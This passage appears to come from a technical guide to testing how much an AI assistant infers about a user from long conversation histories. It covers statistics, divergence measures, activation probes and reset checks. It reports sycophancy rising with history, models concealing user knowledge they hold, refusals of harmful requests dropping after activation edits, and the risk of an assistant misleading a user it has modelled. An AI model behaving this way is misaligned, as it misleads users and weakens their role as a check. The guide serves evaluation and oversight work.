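n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. The 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance, meaning a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, an 80% chance of finding the difference if it exists. With 0.6 and 0.7 this gives

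n = 7.85 × (0.24 + 0.21) / 0.01 ≈ 353,

or about 350 engineers in each group. Halving the difference to 5 points would roughly quadruple that.

The formula assumes different people in each group. The three-history test uses the same engineers in every condition, so the firm can count only those whom the judge gets right under one condition and wrong under the other. If those engineers make up 20% of the sample, a sample of about 155 is enough. Asking the judge about more traits also helps, but less than adding people, because one engineer's traits tend to be correlated.

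A firm with forty engineers could reliably detect only a large difference, such as a rise from 60% to about 87%, if it treated the groups as separate. The bigger danger is wrongly concluding that there is no difference. If the judge scored 60% in both groups of forty, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from −21 to +21 points. With 350 in each group, it would run from −7 to +7. A small firm should therefore report the upper end of the interval, not just that it "found no significant difference", or combine its test with those of other firms that use the same assistant.

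### Measuring what changes when the history is deleted

A judge can only look for traits that someone thought to ask about. The second measurement doesn't need a list of traits or any correct answers. It deletes the history, rebuilds the cache and measures how far the assistant's probabilities shift. Chlon and Huang, who derive the measure from their law, use the KL divergence for this:

D = Σ p(y | history) × log₂ [ p(y | history) / p(y | no history) ],

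where the sum runs over all possible replies y. D is the average number of extra bits needed to encode the assistant's replies with the probabilities it would have had without the history. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical, and it grows as replies that the history makes likely become improbable without it.

Suppose the only choice is between a bolted and a welded joint.

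| History in the window | Bolted | Welded | D, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| The engineer's own | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.33 |
| A colleague who slightly prefers bolts | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| A colleague who prefers welds | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.27 |

D can't measure knowledge of the user by itself, as the last row shows. The welding colleague's history moves the probabilities almost as far as the engineer's own, but makes the assistant worse at predicting her. The firm should also compute the divergence between the probabilities given her history and those given each colleague's. If it is close to zero for every request, the assistant would reply nearly the same way whichever engineer's history it had, so there is no sign of knowledge about her in particular. If it is large, the judge has to determine whether the difference reflects her traits.

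A real reply has far too many possible wordings to list. The firm can instead draw m replies with the history in place, compute the probability of each one with and without the history, and average the results:

D ≈ (1/m) Σ log₂ [ p(yᵢ | history) / p(yᵢ | no history) ].

This requires the model's probability for each token. If the provider doesn't supply them, the firm can ask a multiple-choice question many times and estimate the probabilities from how often each answer comes up.

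The model has to rebuild the cache by processing the remaining text again from the start, because each entry contains information from the text before it. Blocking attention to the deleted passage would leave traces of it in every later entry. With a hosted model, the firm can force the rebuild by sending a new prompt that refers to no stored response. If the firm deletes one of the engineer's messages, it should also delete the replies that the message influenced.

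The firm can also delete part of a history to measure what that part adds. Chlon and Huang pair each deletion with a control that removes text of the same form but irrelevant content. In a model that reconstructs three-dimensional shapes, deleting 300 points that showed a particular feature caused a loss of 17.66 bits per query, while deleting 300 matched points elsewhere caused a loss of 0.001. For the engineer, the firm could compare deleting fifty exchanges about her preferences with deleting fifty of equal length about unit conversions. It could also delete the oldest half of an episode. If this barely changes D, the assistant would have known about as much from an episode half as long.

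### Why asking the model is not enough

It would take far less work to ask the assistant what it has learned about the engineer. An accurate answer shows that the model has the information, but a blank one is only weak evidence that it doesn't. In Jain and colleagues' study, models often declined to guess a participant's political views. Yet when participants compared political explanations written with and without their history, they rated the two differently in 48% of pairs, and some noticed a difference even when the model couldn't summarise their views. The replies may just have been inconsistent, but asking the model about the user would not have revealed that they had changed.

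*Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?* found a similar gap in the small model Llama 3.2-3B. The study could distinguish four user age groups from the model's internal state, which adjusted within one or two turns when the apparent user changed. But the model was poor at acknowledging this age information when asked.

Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, trained a decoder to translate a model's internal state into descriptions of its user. The decoder worked better than questioning the model directly, and its output predicted how the model's behaviour would change when they edited that state. Telling an assistant not to mention personal traits could make testing harder, because the traits might still shape its replies while leaving less visible evidence.

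### Reading user attributes from internal activations

A firm that runs an open-weight model can examine its activations, the lists of numbers that pass between its layers. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property from these numbers. In 2024 a research team used probes to build a dashboard for the chat model LLaMa2Chat-13B. The dashboard showed users the model's apparent estimates of their age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, and let them change those estimates.

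A probe's performance depends heavily on the examples used to train it. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) trained probes on short user introductions. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, tested such probes on three models with seven or eight billion weights. On a scale from 0 to 1, the probes scored 0.98–0.99 on similar introductions but 0.39–0.43 on natural conversations. Probes trained on natural conversations scored 0.70–0.72 on other such conversations. An engineer rarely introduces herself as a cautious person, so a firm that tested its probes on explicit statements would greatly overestimate how well they work in natural conversations.

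Holmov and colleagues used two frozen copies of the same model. One copy read a conversation and answered multiple-choice questions about the user, such as income level or intent, and its probabilities served as the target. The method then compresses that copy's activation h into a short vector v and adds it to the activation h′ of the other copy, which has not seen the conversation:

v = A h,

new activation = h′ + B v.

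Training adjusts only the matrices A and B to minimise the KL divergence between the two copies' answers. Since v is the second copy's only source of information about the conversation, it must contain whatever the model needs to answer questions about the user. It has 128 numbers, 1/32 as many as the full activation, yet probes on it scored within four points of probes on the full activation.

Editing the vector also showed that this information affects behaviour. Moving v towards a different user changed 78% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers about the chosen attribute, while applying the same method to the full activation changed 21%. When Holmov and colleagues shifted the user's inferred intent from hostile to benign, without changing the harmful requests, refusals fell from 98% to 62%. This suggests that the firm's test should include some requests that the assistant ought to refuse, although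 months of friendly conversation might not have the same effect as editing the activations directly.

*Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wu and Le, 2026) compared matched conversations with and without demographic cues in five models. An internal signal correlated with the change in recommendations, at up to 0.87. Removing the signal for one cue often suppressed that cue's influence better than telling the model to ignore demographics, but it left the influence of other cues undisturbed only for some models and attributes.

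Probes have two limits. Holmov and colleagues' method finds the answers the model would give about a user, which may be wrong, so a firm still has to compare them with traits it has measured itself. A probe may also score well because of the text alone. Garg re-examined four influential probing studies, including one on users' demographics, and found that simple predictions from the input text largely explained some of their results. A firm's baseline would be a classifier trained on the engineers' own messages. If a probe does no better than that classifier, its score shows that the history contains the trait but not that the model has inferred it.

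### How accumulated history changes behaviour

Jain and colleagues' experiment comes close to the three-history test. Each of the 38 students used one chatbot in a single continuous conversation. The researchers then gave several models ten personal dilemmas in which an online community had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They counted a reply as sycophantic, or too eager to agree, if it didn't suggest any fault on the writer's part. They compared the models' replies when given no history, the student's own history, a memory profile distilled from it, and randomly chosen synthetic chats of equal length. The last three columns show the change from no history, in percentage points.

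| Model | Sycophantic replies, no history | Synthetic chats | Own history | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +5 | +4 | +16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +9 | +12 | +45 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +15 | +25 | no significant change |

Synthetic chats containing nothing about the student affected GPT-4.1 Mini as much as the student's own chats, so the increase from history is not evidence that information about the student caused it. A test without the synthetic chats would not have shown this. Llama's figures are less certain because some histories made it produce gibberish, and the researchers excluded 55% of the synthetic histories and 38% of the students' own. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change with either the students' histories or their profiles. The memory profiles came with an instruction to personalise, which may account for part of their effect.

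This matters most when the engineer asks the assistant to check her own decision. A more agreeable assistant gives her less independent criticism, even if it has learned nothing about her. It could also agree with her because of what it knows about her. When Jain and colleagues asked for political explanations, history alone didn't bring the explanations closer to the student's views. But each one-point rise in how accurately the model understood those views, on a five-point scale, raised the match by 0.12 to 0.20 on a four-point scale. The engineer is more likely to find an explanation convincing when it is framed in her own way, whether or not it is right.

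A long history can also change the positions a model takes. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) recorded models' answers to a set of questions, had the models debate or read, and then asked the questions again. After ten rounds of debate about moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its stated positions. Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its answers on political questions after reading long texts. When GPT-5 did its own research instead, it changed only 1.7% of its positions.

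The models also did tasks in which their choice of tool implied a position. Over two to ten rounds of persuasion, their stated positions shifted early and then stabilised, but their tool choices kept changing as the conversation grew. Testing only an assistant's stated opinions could therefore miss continuing changes in its actions. The persuader was another model arguing a case, and ordinary engineering work is less one-sided. But an engineer who defends thin margins for months may still persuade the assistant, and its approval of her next thin bracket would then add little to her own judgement.

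How a system presents old messages also matters. In RealCompanion, labeling messages found by a search as "retrieved memories" made models bring up the past 10 to 14 percentage points more often. When Behnam and colleagues gave the most recent messages the same label, it made no clear difference.

Behnam and colleagues also tested messages that needed nothing from the past. Models never referred to earlier messages when they were given none, but did so in 60.8% of cases when ten were supplied regardless of relevance. The firm therefore has to test with the same headings and search tools as its live product, because a test on plain transcripts could underestimate how much the assistant uses what it knows. A remark the engineer made about one bridge may shape the assistant's advice on an unrelated one, and she may mistake that advice for a fresh opinion.

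A more serious failure would be for the assistant to use what it has learned about the engineer to mislead her, a danger that *Language Models Model Us* also raises. None of these experiments tested for deliberate deception. The firm can come closer to testing for it by planting a flaw in a design, asking the assistant for a summary under each of the three histories, and having the engineer review all three summaries without knowing which is which. If she misses the flaw more often in the summary from her own history, the assistant's knowledge of her has made her a less effective check on it.

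### Signs of a reset that limits nothing

**Scores level off well before the cap.** Suppose the firm resets every 200 exchanges and the judge's results fit a curve with k = 5. The assistant explains 83% of the variance in the trait after 25 exchanges, 91% after 50 and 98% after 200. Shortening the episode from 200 exchanges to 50 would barely reduce what the assistant learns, and the firm would need a cap of five to hold the explained variance to half. Scores can also level off at a low ceiling, perhaps because the engineer's work seldom shows the trait. The reset does nothing in that case either, but the assistant learns less about the trait.

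**Scores recover within a few exchanges of a reset.** The firm should run the judge immediately after a reset and again after 1, 5 and 20 exchanges. With k = 5, the assistant is back to 50% after five exchanges and 80% after twenty, and averages 91% over a 200-exchange episode. If the judge can tell the engineers apart when they have sent only the standard request, something has carried over through the reset, and the firm has to find it before adjusting the cap. If the scores start at the floor and climb quickly, the reset works, but the episodes are too long or the engineer's messages reveal too much.

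**A summary restores the scores.** If the firm passes a handover summary to each new episode, it should add a run with only that summary as history. The share it restores is

(score with summary − score with no history) / (score with full history − score with no history).

If the judge scores 60% with no history, 75% with the full history and 72% with the summary, the summary has restored 80% of the full history's 15-point lead. The firm should also measure how readily the model agrees with the user, because the memory profiles in Jain and colleagues' study made two of the three models in the table much more sycophantic than the full conversations had. The remedy is to cut the summary down to the state of the task and run the test again.
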